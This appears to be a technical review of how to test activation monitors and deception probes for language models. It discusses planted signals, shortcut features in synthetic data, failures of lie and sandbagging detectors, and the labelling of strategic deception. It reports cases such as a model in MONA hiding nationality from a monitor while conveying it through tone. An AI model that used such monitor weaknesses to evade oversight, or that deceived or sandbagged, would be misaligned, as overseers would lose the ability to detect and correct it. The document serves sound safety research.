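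Gao's guarantee on false alarms requires that a monitor raise an alarm only when a score exceeds the threshold, but the earlier records used a rule that also raised an alarm when the score equaled it. Gao found the discrepancy in a later audit, corrected it and disclosed it. No decision changed, because no test score equaled a threshold. Gao also wrote 20 constructed cases for the program that decides what a researcher can claim from each result. Some check that the program gives a monitor with an infinite threshold no credit for its zero false-alarm rate.

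### Switching the detector off

An alarm on a planted case may come from a rule other than the intended detector, or the monitor may raise an alarm on everything. The tester can use fault injection to check, by disabling the detector, running the same case again and confirming that the alarm disappears. With a linear probe, this can be as simple as setting all the weights to zero. The tester can also introduce the faults in the table, for example by reversing the sign, and check that the tests catch each one.

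Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, used fault injection to test an observer that monitors an AI agent in daily use. The observer's detectors read the agent's finished text, not its activations, so the study is evidence about a testing method rather than about activation monitors. Wu wanted to catch cases where the system turns an internal error into fluent, plausible output. In one earlier incident, the agent had turned pages of error messages into an analysis of a "platform crisis". Wu wrote five fixed rules based on such incidents and used a language model to judge whatever the rules flagged.

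In the October 2026 study, the rules caught all six known faults and raised no false alarms on four clean outputs. When Wu disabled the rule responsible for catching each fault, all six went undetected, which confirmed that the detections depended on those rules. Wu checked this because the same system had once contained 67 checks that ran on empty strings for months. Wu then tried four new kinds of fault, such as an invented conference acceptance, and the rules caught none of them.

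Wu had written the rules to catch those incidents, so the 6 out of 6 is not an estimate of a detection rate. Four new cases are also too few to estimate one (a true rate as high as 60% would be compatible with the result). The misses happened because an invented acceptance contains no error codes or stock phrases for a fixed rule to match. The observer also could not detect 16 of the 24 incidents in Wu's records, because they had left nothing in the user-facing text for it to read.

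The observer also had ten silent failures, some of them mundane. Its launcher never loaded the settings file that contained the on switch, so turning it on would have had no effect. Wu found this by checking the switch before using it. On the first day of live operation, the observer added its verdicts to the list after the system had prepared the scoring step, so the reports were labelled as affecting the scores when they didn't. And if the observer failed to write its daily report, the surrounding script discarded the error and recorded a success. Planting a fault and tracing it through to a changed score and a delivered report would have exposed the first two failures. Finding the third would have required making the report fail on purpose.

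Testing can also do harm. For about two months, the observer's automated tests wrote invented failures into the live system's records, which Wu needed to decide whether to switch it on. Anyone who plants alarms in a working system should label them so that nobody later counts them as real.

After Wu switched the observer on, it ran for 12 days without flagging anything. Because there were no alarms to count, Wu reported its precision, the share of alarms that are real, as undefined rather than perfect.

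### Correct machinery and accurate monitoring

Ray checked a calculated error curve by simulating a judge whose scores followed two normal distributions and comparing its errors with the curve at 40 thresholds. The largest gap was within 2.5 standard deviations of the simulation's random error. With 40 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce a bigger gap more than a third of the time, so the agreement is about as good as could be expected. The simulation confirmed the formula and the code, but it could not be used to predict how accurate real judges would be. On 132 benchmark instructions, the AUROCs of Ray's 23 language-model judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.86.

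*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control Operational Procedures* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two questions particularly well. It presents a monitor that checks whether pilots and controllers follow procedure, for example whether a pilot reads an instruction back in time. Software transcribes the radio traffic, a language model turns each sentence into a formal statement, and the monitor uses logical rules to compare the statements with the aircraft's movements.

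Serious violations are rare, and nobody can provoke them in live traffic, so the researchers tested the rules on altered versions of 255 real events. For example, they deleted a required reply or moved it half a second past its deadline. This produced 1,495 synthetic situations, 831 of them violations, and the rules gave the right verdict on all of them.

The accuracy test used three hours of real traffic from one airport, in which human annotators had found 12 violations without seeing the monitor's output. The best version of the full system had a precision of 0.79 and a detection rate of 0.92, which corresponds to 11 violations caught and three false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.85. With a different language model in the system, the same rules caught only 4 of the 12 violations in the same recordings. This problem did not show up in the 1,495 correct verdicts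 because those tests covered the rules but not the step that turns speech into statements.

An activation monitor's probe reads activations that the model's own layers compute from a situation. A test that plants a signal directly in the activations skips that computation.

### The tester chooses the strength

Suppose a tester plants a signal with a separation of $d = 4$ and sets the threshold for 1% false alarms. In the two-normal model, the monitor catches 95% of the planted cases. If the real unsafe behaviour shifts the scores by only 1.5 standard deviations, the monitor catches 20% at the same threshold. The monitor is working properly in both cases, and the 95% mostly reflects how strong a signal the tester chose to plant.

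A tester can get almost any result on constructed activations by choosing the strength of the planted signal. For example, planting a signal with $d = 5.4$ gives 99% detection at 0.1% false alarms.

A failure on planted cases is still informative. If the monitor caught only 60% of 200 planted cases at $d = 4$, either its implementation or the assumed distribution of scores would have to be wrong. Requiring a pass before spending money on harder tests makes sense, but the planted detection rate shouldn't appear in the same column as rates measured on real behaviour.

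### Artificial activations differ from real ones

The background vectors can also be misleading. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, October 2026) compared natural activations, taken from random positions in ordinary documents, with several kinds of imitation. Its "Gaussian" imitations are random vectors drawn with the same mean and covariances as the natural activations (covariances describe how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together). Its "shuffled" imitations are made by swapping each number at random among the natural activations, which keeps each number's mean and variance but breaks the links between numbers.

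They then passed each vector through part of the model and divided the output vector's length by the input vector's length. Natural activations usually grew moderately, while the imitations often shrank. A threshold on this ratio was enough to tell them apart at many layers.

| Model | Gaussian, best layer | Gaussian, weakest layer | Shuffled, best layer | Shuffled, weakest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
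| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.835 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.990 | 0.525 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.998 | 0.503 |

The numbers are AUROCs for distinguishing natural from artificial activations, over the layers that Finlayson and colleagues list. The two are almost perfectly separable at the best layers, but the threshold does little better than chance at the weakest ones. The test set had only 128 activations, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results slightly inflates the reported performance. In some experiments, the researchers also removed all the preceding text except a start marker, so the model was not processing normal documents. They describe the work as largely exploratory, and it did not involve a safety monitor.

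A linear probe doesn't measure how a vector grows in later layers, and its scores on Gaussian imitations have the same mean and standard deviation as its scores on natural activations, so the finding doesn't show that a monitor tested on artificial vectors will fail on real ones. But the probe's score on a Gaussian vector is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, which follows a normal distribution exactly. A false-alarm rate measured on Gaussian vectors therefore only repeats the two-normal calculation and has the same weakness at strict thresholds.

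Shuffled vectors can be far more misleading. Take a hypothetical activation of 4,000 numbers, each with a variance of 1, and a probe that simply adds them up. If every pair of numbers has a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the score is

$$4{,}000 + 4{,}000 \times 3{,}999 \times 0.01 \approx 164{,}000,$$

and its standard deviation is about 405. Shuffling removes the correlations, which leaves a variance of 4,000 and a standard deviation of about 63. A signal that raises the score by 607 then has a separation of 1.5 on the real activations and 9.6 on the shuffled ones. The monitor would look nearly perfect in the test and poor in use, with no fault in its code.

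Recorded real activations avoid this problem because only the planted signal is artificial, but the tester still has to be careful about where to add it. When Finlayson and colleagues put artificial vectors into Llama, the vectors behaved more and more like natural ones as they passed through further layers, which the researchers interpret as a kind of error correction. A signal added several layers before the probe might therefore fade or change on the way, so it is safer to measure its strength at the layer the probe reads.

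### Artificial activations with known features

A more ambitious approach is to generate activations with realistic internal structure. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this for sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into a small number of active directions called features. Researchers hope that each feature represents something recognisable, such as a language or a profession. Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found them. *SynthSAEBench* provides artificial activations whose features are all known.

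The standard version has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To make one activation, the program decides at random which features are active, with some far more common than others. Many features belong to trees, and a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" would require "dog". Two branches from the same parent can't be active together. The program then gives each active feature a random magnitude $c_i$ and adds everything up:

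$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a fixed offset. About 34 features are active at once on average. Because there are many more features than dimensions, their directions overlap and interfere with one another, as researchers believe happens in real models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a lower-bound test. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions, so one that fails on data built to satisfy that assumption is unlikely to work on a real model. None of the autoencoders they tried recovered the features perfectly, but logistic-regression probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average AUROC of 0.9999.

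The benchmark is a very easy test for an activation monitor, because a linear probe looks for a direction and every feature in the benchmark is one. The artificial features also have no meaning, so none of them represents high stakes or deception. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that they could not know the right number of features or the right correlations, that some real concepts may not be single directions, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to imitate.

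Artificial activations are more useful for checking whether the tests themselves are accurate. In May 2026 Chanin audited six measures that researchers use to rank sparse autoencoders. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, where their true quality is known, and checked whether the measures ranked them correctly. Sparse probing, which measures how well a few of an autoencoder's outputs predict a label, did reasonably well. Its rank correlation with true quality was between 0.48 and 0.87 on the relevant tasks.

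Another measure, spurious correlation removal, did badly. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the known features, and the measure, at its usual setting, ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. An experiment on a real language model could not have shown this as clearly, because nobody can build a perfect autoencoder for one.

Chanin could not use this method on two of the six measures. One depends on verbal descriptions of features, which artificial features don't have, and the other on changing a real language model's answers. The results also depended on the artificial data, with the correlation between spurious correlation removal scores and true quality ranging from +0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations. Chanin cautions that passing these checks doesn't prove a measure correct on real models.

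Chanin also tried a form of fault injection on an autoencoder for a real model, Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder has one part that picks out features and another that rebuilds the activation from them. Chanin shuffled the directions in the rebuilding part, which should ruin the autoencoder, but three of the six measures hardly changed (sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857) because they don't use that part. A test suite for a monitor could easily have a similar gap. For example, a suite that checks only the probe's scores will pass a monitor whose threshold is wrong.

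### Sweeping the strength

The best way to answer the objection about strength is to plant signals at many strengths and plot the detection rate against the separation. The tester can then locate a separation measured on real unsafe cases on this sensitivity curve.

Physicists routinely run similar tests. *All-sky Searches for Continuous Gravitational Waves from Isolated Neutron Stars* (2026) describes adding simulated signals of different strengths to real detector data and measuring what fraction the search finds at each strength. The strength at which it finds 95% counts as its sensitivity. The detectors' operators also add their own test signals, and one search method found only three of the 13 within its range. Knowing the method's sensitivity keeps this result from being mistaken for a serious failure, because the signals that never crossed the search's threshold were close to or below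 the strength it could detect.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a precedent from neural network research, reports a negative result and tests how large an effect had to be for the analysis to detect it. The researchers injected a known signal at increasing strengths and converted the injected and real signals to the same scale. Detection became reliable at 0.710 on that scale, while the real measurement was 0.092, nearly eight times smaller. The negative result therefore does not rule out weaker effects that the analysis would probably have missed.

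Applying the idea to activation monitors is an inference from these precedents. The tester would fix the threshold on real safe cases, then plant signals in other real safe activations, starting at $d = 0$. The detection rate at $d = 0$ should match the false-alarm rate, which is a useful check. If the scores follow the two-normal model, 80% detection at 1% false alarms requires a separation of about 3.2, so a real separation of 1.5 would be less than half of what the operator needs.

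A tester with real unsafe cases can count how many the monitor catches, but when there are few cases, the curve can give a somewhat more precise estimate of the detection rate. Catching 4 of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 44%. Estimating the average separation from the same 20 cases and reading the rate off the curve gives roughly 10% to 35%, if the threshold is well established and the model holds. The curve can also help explain a low detection rate. If the monitor catches planted signals as often as it should but the real separation is small, the tester needs to improve the probe rather than look for bugs.

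The main weakness of these tests is that a planted signal moves every case by the same amount, which real misbehaviour is unlikely to do. Suppose three eighths of the unsafe cases have a separation of 4 and the rest have none. The average is still 1.5, but at a 1% false alarm rate the monitor catches 36% of the unsafe cases, instead of the 20% it would catch if every case had a separation of 1.5. It misses almost all of the cases with no separation. The tester could imitate this by planting a mixture of strengths, but would need real activations from unsafe cases to know which mixture to use.

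## Tests on written examples run through a real model

A tester can quickly get activations from unsafe cases by writing the cases, or having a language model write them, and running them through the monitored model. This avoids the problems with random and shuffled vectors, but the unsafe and safe examples people write nearly always differ in some way besides safety, and a probe can get an excellent score by detecting that difference instead. Researchers call this a shortcut, and it is hard to notice because the test examples usually contain the same difference.

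### Common recipes and their shortcuts

The simplest way to write test examples is to use a template, a fixed sentence with a gap in it. For example, "How do I make a ___?" is unsafe when filled with "bomb" and safe when filled with "cake". The two questions have the same grammar and nearly the same length, but a probe can separate them by detecting a few dangerous nouns.

Many testers don't write their own prompts but take unsafe ones from one public collection and safe ones from another. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) combined harmful instructions from AdvBench with ordinary ones from Alpaca. Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier using only the final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before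 fitting any probes.

Matched pairs are a more careful method. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 of them to look for signs that a model recognises when someone is testing it. Both prompts in a pair set the same task in a similar style and length, but one reads like a user asking for help and the other mentions a benchmark or test. Matching removes the differences the writer thought of, but a probe could still learn to spot words such as "benchmark", which a realistic test would avoid.

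*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how badly an unmatched difference can mislead. Earlier researchers had trained probes to distinguish exam-style benchmark questions from ordinary user messages, and took the probes' success as evidence that models recognise tests. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The exam questions were originally about twice as long as the user messages, so Devbunova first selected messages of similar length. Another language model then rewrote user messages as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems without changing what they asked.

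| Prompts | Are they from a test? | Called a test by the usual probe | Called a test by a probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Yes | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | Yes | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as exam questions | No | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the layout of exam questions. Their style mattered little, since rewriting the messages in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect. The probe in the last column does much better, but Devbunova tested it on new examples from the same four groups it had trained on, so it may have learned only to recognise each group.

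A probe trained on model-written examples may learn the writing habits of the model that produced them. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) started with between one and ten real spam emails and had GPT-4o mini write more. For their five best probes, adding a modest number of generated emails (2x upsampling) helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance got worse at 10x and 20x. They suspect that the probes had begun to fit the generator's style, and when they read the generated emails, they found some that were very similar to one another.

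Developers often get examples of lying by instructing a model to lie. A monitor can then detect the instruction instead of the lying, because the instruction appears in every dishonest example and no honest one.

### Synthetic training text and real-world test data

Written examples can still be useful despite shortcuts. The strongest early evidence comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who in June 2025 trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations using only text from GPT-4o, then tested them on data from other sources. Their six test sets contained 6,461 cases: chatbot conversations, prompts written to provoke harmful answers, medical transcripts, doctor–patient dialogues, mental-health texts and records of an AI using software tools. The tool records were also synthetic, but people wrote the rest.

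The probes' mean AUROC over these sets was above 0.91, about as good as text monitors built on language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, some of them fine-tuned (trained further) for the task. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B did better with only a written prompt. The probes needed roughly a millionth of the computation that the text monitors did. Combining a probe with a text monitor also saved money. Together, the probe and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor did as well when the monitor read only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain as when it read every case.

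A probe that had learned only GPT-4o's writing habits could not have done this on text written by people. The probe might still have learned to reproduce GPT-4o's ratings of stakes, because GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test sets. The researchers labelled some cases by hand and found substantial agreement with GPT-4o's labels. A bigger concern for an acceptance test is that they removed every case that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes, or rated with low confidence. Real traffic includes those cases, and a monitor will probably make more mistakes on them.

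The probe still relied on some shortcuts. It flagged a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A prompt that asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street scored lower than the harassment request would have alone. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended use improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed even the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. So there was a gap between the synthetic text and the test data, but a small amount of real data closed much of it.

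This is an earlier result, and its comparison with text monitors is especially dated because far stronger models can now be used as text monitors. The detection rate was only 43% at a 1% false alarm rate. When Gao later re-examined the data, even a monitor that combined activations with text missed its target.

### How many examples, and of how many kinds

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, asked how much text a developer has to generate to train a probe. The October study covers three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT with between 10 and 590 examples, drew eight samples at each size, and tested the probes on 14 sets totalling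 6,462 conversations. Most of the test sets for harmful replies, and all of those for instructions, pair two replies to the same prompt, so a probe that recognises only the topic would score no better than chance on these pairs.

As the number of training examples grows, a probe's AUROC rises and then levels off. Checkervarty fitted a curve to each case and measured the half-gain size, the number of examples needed for half of the total improvement. Each test set represents one kind of conversation. In one instructions test set, for example, the assistant refuses a harmless request, and in another it keeps an old answer after the user supplies a new document.

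| | High-stakes situation | Harmful reply | Reply follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median half-gain size, training on a mixture | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| Median half-gain size, training on the tested kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| AUROC on other kinds after training on one, generated text | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| The same, real text | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The third concept looks much harder in the first row but barely harder in the second. A probe can learn any single kind of disobedience from about a dozen examples, but learning to detect unnecessary refusals doesn't help it much in detecting outdated answers. High-stakes situations, by contrast, have enough in common that examples of one kind mostly teach the probe to detect the others.

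Checkervarty turns this into a rule for budgeting. Suppose a concept has $K$ kinds, and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of $T$ on the others. The number of examples needed from a mixture is then roughly the number needed for a single kind, multiplied by

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T).$$

The multiplier is 1 if the probe transfers perfectly ($T = 1$) and $K$ if it does no better than chance on other kinds ($T = 0.5$). For instructions, with $K = 6$ and the real-text value of $T = 0.59$, the rule predicts a multiplier of 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. The predictions were within a factor of two of the measured values on 12 of 14 test sets with real text and 8 of 13 with generated text, which is good enough for planning.

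Generating more text does not make up for missing kinds of examples. When the generators got only a description of the concept and one example, the instruction probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 after 590 examples. With text from Llama-3.3-70B, they reached 0.78 at 80 examples and then fell back to 0.71. Probes trained on real examples from the test sources reached 0.98, so the activations did contain the information needed for detection. Listing the kinds of examples in the generator's prompt helped a lot, but the list described the test sets Checkervarty would use, and a developer often won't know what traffic to expect.

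The study is about training data and reports no operating points. It is still relevant to acceptance tests, because a detection rate measured on one kind of misbehaviour may be a poor predictor of the rate on another. Computing $T$ on the test cases would show how risky it is to generalise.

### Probes for lying

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined a popular recipe for deception probes. The developer writes a factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, as the model's answer to two different instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. A linear probe then learns to tell from the answer's activations which instruction came before it. The developer leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe doesn't simply learn whether the statement is true.

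The researchers trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer. They calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice accounted for. The instructions accounted for 70.6%, and no other choice accounted for more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

The researchers next looked for better instructions, and tested the resulting probes on ten sets of the model's own honest and deceptive answers. The standard instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation cases, gained 0.032. Choosing a different probe for each test set, from a collection aimed at particular types of deception such as bluffing or concealment, gained 0.108. But they chose those probes by trying them all on the test set and keeping the best, so 0.108 is an upper bound that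 developers should not expect to reach.

Two further checks suggest that the ceiling isn't entirely due to luck. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a test set, it came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a new test set for each of 16 types of deception. The probe matched to each type beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 sets but ranked in the top three on only 8.

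Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect particular kinds of deceptive intent, and that an organisation should first decide which kind it is worried about. A less encouraging explanation also fits. The two halves of the training set differ only in the instruction, so the probe may be detecting traces of the instruction, such as the model playing a part. The standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about aircraft safety when the prompt had cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson. On one set, in which the prompts pressure the model to contradict facts it knows, its AUROC was 0.374, so it usually gave the honest answers higher scores than the lies. (Whether a model that lies on instruction is deceiving anybody is a separate dispute.)

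*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a 2026 workshop paper by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports a different shortcut in a detector for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The detector caught 89% of cases on a test set with text from several models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. It had learned to recognise which model was writing, and could even tell two models' honest answers apart.

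The detector read text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a finished text, so the collapse doesn't measure how activation monitors perform. But the same mistake is easy to make with activations. A developer may collect attacks from one model and harmless work from another, then run everything through the monitored model. The activations would reflect the difference in writing style, and a probe could use it to tell the two sets apart.

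### Two directions for harm

Llorente-Saguer's April study suggests that the direction in a model's activation space along which harmful requests score high depends a good deal on how the researcher extracts it. People sometimes call it "the harm direction", as if there were only one.

Llorente-Saguer fitted linear probes on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for each of 12 small models. One method took the highest value of each number in the activation across all tokens in a prompt. Another used only the activation at the last token. On the four models that allowed a comparison, both methods gave probes with a mean AUROC of 0.99, but their directions were on average 73° apart. After Llorente-Saguer erased the last-token direction from the activations and refitted the probes, the AUROC of the last-token probes fell by 0.19 to 0.40, while that of the highest-value probes changed by at most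 0.02.

The two methods can produce different directions because they summarise a prompt differently, and the summaries can separate the classes in different ways. A tester therefore can't take a direction from one paper and use it to check another developer's monitor. The directions here are 73° apart, which gives a cosine of 0.29, so a signal planted along one would raise the other probe's score by less than a third as much as a signal of the same size planted along that probe's own direction. A high AUROC also doesn't show that the probe has found what the model uses to recognise harm.

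Across the study's 12 models, the best fitting method and the simplest one had similar mean AUROCs (0.982 and 0.975), but at 1% false alarms they caught 79.7% and 70.6% of harmful prompts. Two specialised text monitors did better on the same prompts, with Llama Guard 3 catching 93.2% and WildGuard 99.6%. A third, ShieldGemma, caught only 30.4% despite an AUROC of 0.94.

### GAVEL's rules over concepts

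A probe for "scams" can learn anything that scam examples have in common. To limit this, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, detect simpler concepts and combine them with explicit rules. They define 23 concepts, such as making a threat, asking someone to click on something, and discussing tax. The rule for phishing raises an alarm if the model is creating content and the conversation also involves personal information or telling someone to click on something or provide something.

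GPT-4.1 wrote several hundred short examples of each concept for training the detector. The researchers then told the monitored model to revise each example while thinking about the concept, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They found that this gave clearer signals than having the model read the examples. The detector, a small recurrent network, learned to recognise the concepts from these activations. When running, it marks the concepts it finds at each token, and the rule usually applies to all the concepts found in the conversation so far.

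For each of nine kinds of misuse, the tests used 100 misuse conversations and 500 safe ones on closely related subjects (another 50 misuse conversations served to set the thresholds). On Mistral-7B, the mean AUROC was 0.99 and the false alarm rate never exceeded 2%. The published averages imply a detection rate of about 92%. Splitting misuse into concepts seems to help. A classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse had a mean AUROC of 0.97, but it gave false alarms on 7% of safe conversations on average and on 35% of those related to phishing.

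However, GPT-4.1 also wrote the test conversations. On about 500 natural conversations from each of two outside collections, the false alarm rate was 0.8% for one and 8.8% for the other. The higher rate is several times the worst rate on safe conversations that the researchers had designed to be difficult. The 2% figure alone is not enough to justify deploying a blocking monitor.

The rules have the advantage of being easy to inspect, and inspection reveals some problems. The rule for election propaganda requires only that the model is creating content and that the subject is electoral politics, so a school essay on voting systems would satisfy it. The rule for shopping scams requires personal information, payment and a request to do something, but an honest shop assistant's conversation with a customer can also include all three. Such a rule can look precise on a test set if the safe conversations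 happen to lack one of its conditions.

### Controls that expose shortcuts

The most direct control is to pair each unsafe response with a safe one that the same model wrote to the same prompt. The pairs in Checkervarty's test sets share a prompt but not always an author. Some pair a reply from an existing collection with a refusal from a template, and a probe could tell those apart by style. Lin and colleagues recommend also running the procedure on two sets of honest answers. If the detector can separate them, its score on lies is suspect. They also advise controlling for whether answers are correct, because they found that a text monitor's suspicion scores were confounded with correctness.

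Hard safe cases resemble unsafe ones on the surface. For example, the public collection XSTest includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect malicious prompts. The probes gave false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of malicious prompts with something harmless, such as bread instead of bombs, while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. Rewording the harmless prompts removed most of the false alarms, which suggests that sentence structure had caused them.

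A text-only baseline shows how much of a score simple features of the wording could explain. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes on counts of single words and short phrases. It was more than 95% accurate on most combinations of data, compared with at least 98% for the probes. The test was therefore too easy to show that the probes were doing anything other than counting words, though this doesn't prove that they were counting words. A tester should report the baseline's detection rate next to the probe's, at the same false-alarm rate.

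To check how much of a probe's score could be luck, the tester shuffles the "safe" and "unsafe" labels at random and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Suppose a tester tries 80 layers on 100 cases, half of them unsafe, and keeps the best. A useless probe averages 50% accuracy with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of 80 would reach about 62% if the layers' results were independent. The results with shuffled labels show how high a score this selection can produce by chance. They can't show whether the probe relies on a shortcut such as punctuation, because shuffling also breaks the link between punctuation and the labels.

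Holding out whole sources is the most demanding of these controls, and probably the most valuable. Most studies set aside about a fifth of their examples at random for testing, so every source appears in both the training and test sets. When Wang and colleagues trained on one malicious collection and tested on others, detection fell sharply. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B was 99.6% accurate on held-out examples from its own sources but caught 13% of the prompts in a new collection, HarmBench. A probe trained on a different collection, ForbiddenQuestions, caught 0.5%.

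Llorente-Saguer's probes, by contrast, transferred to HarmBench with an AUROC of 0.96. The two results may be compatible, because Wang and colleagues kept the classifier's original decision boundary, which can fail completely on a new source even if harmful prompts still tend to score higher than safe ones. The difference may also come from their data, since ForbiddenQuestions contains questions and the harmless Alpaca collection is mostly instructions. A probe could separate the two by sentence type and then classify harmful instructions as safe. Llorente-Saguer trained on instructions in both classes.

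Other detectors lose accuracy in the same way. Researchers at Anthropic got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on types held out of training.

Holding out sources also guards against a problem that Han (2026) measured in Korean dialect generation, in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*. Han trained language models to write dialect using synthetic text, which a program had made by inserting dialect words from a list. The usual score counted dialect words from the same list. Han set aside a fifth of the words and used only those for scoring. A model whose training text could include these words achieved 91.8% of the improvement that real dialect data gave, compared with 8.1% for a model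 whose training text excluded them. Yet the second model did slightly better on three measures that didn't use the list, including how well the models understood dialect. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the two sets of training text shared only two thirds of their source sentences, but these limitations could hardly account for such a large gap.

A test made the same way as the training data overstates success. A monitor's developer makes this mistake by using the same language model and list of scenarios to generate both the training and the test conversations. It is safer to have someone else write the test cases, using a different model and without seeing the developer's list.

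## Arguments about which cases count as the unsafe behaviour

Someone has to decide which test cases are unsafe. This is easy for a request for bomb-making instructions, but it is much harder to decide whether a model is deceiving its users. If the labels are wrong, the detection rate measures how well the monitor detects something other than the unsafe behaviour.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the most thorough argument for pessimism. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test because it expects this to get it deployed. Developers can usually find and correct simpler faults, such as flattery, by measuring behaviour, but a strategic deceiver might work around the measurement.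 They argue that researchers have too few examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty to measure how well a detector works. Labelling is difficult because the label depends on what the model believes and wants, and a transcript contains only what it wrote.

### Three ways to mislabel a case

Smith and colleagues ask whether a language model trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears is more like an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, or a poker player, who bluffs because of what the other players will think. The model may be following a hidden plan or may have learned a reflex, and the transcripts could be identical in either case.

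The loan-application example comes from *MONA* (2025). A model summarises an application, then uses only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model left nationality out but described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's reward fell sharply, so its decisions still depended on nationality.

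This looks like a scheme to fool the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely in such a narrow task. An accident in the original experiment supports them. The researchers once reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. A model that was hiding nationality to escape a penalty would have had no reason to go on hiding it. (The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.)

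Role-play causes a different problem, because a model playing a part can say false things without deceiving anyone. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure how readily models lie by asking about a fact under pressure to misstate it, asking again neutrally, and counting a contradiction as a lie. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether some classified documents are safe. When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured the President that the documents were safe and described its own ramrod posture and steady gaze. It seemed to be writing fiction. When asked who would write such prompts, the model often guessed an AI researcher, but seldom did so for prompts from real applications. Smith and colleagues admit that the question may have made the model think about realism. But Ren and colleagues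 don't check for intent either; they say they built it into the scenarios.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another developer's model. A tester who knows the model is Gemini would label "I am Qwen" a lie. Yet Gemini kept this identity after a user told it to stop role-playing, a request that almost always ended the personas in MASK. When the instructions instead told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, Gemini did drop the identity on request, so obedience alone doesn't explain why it persisted in the first case. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make the answer honest.

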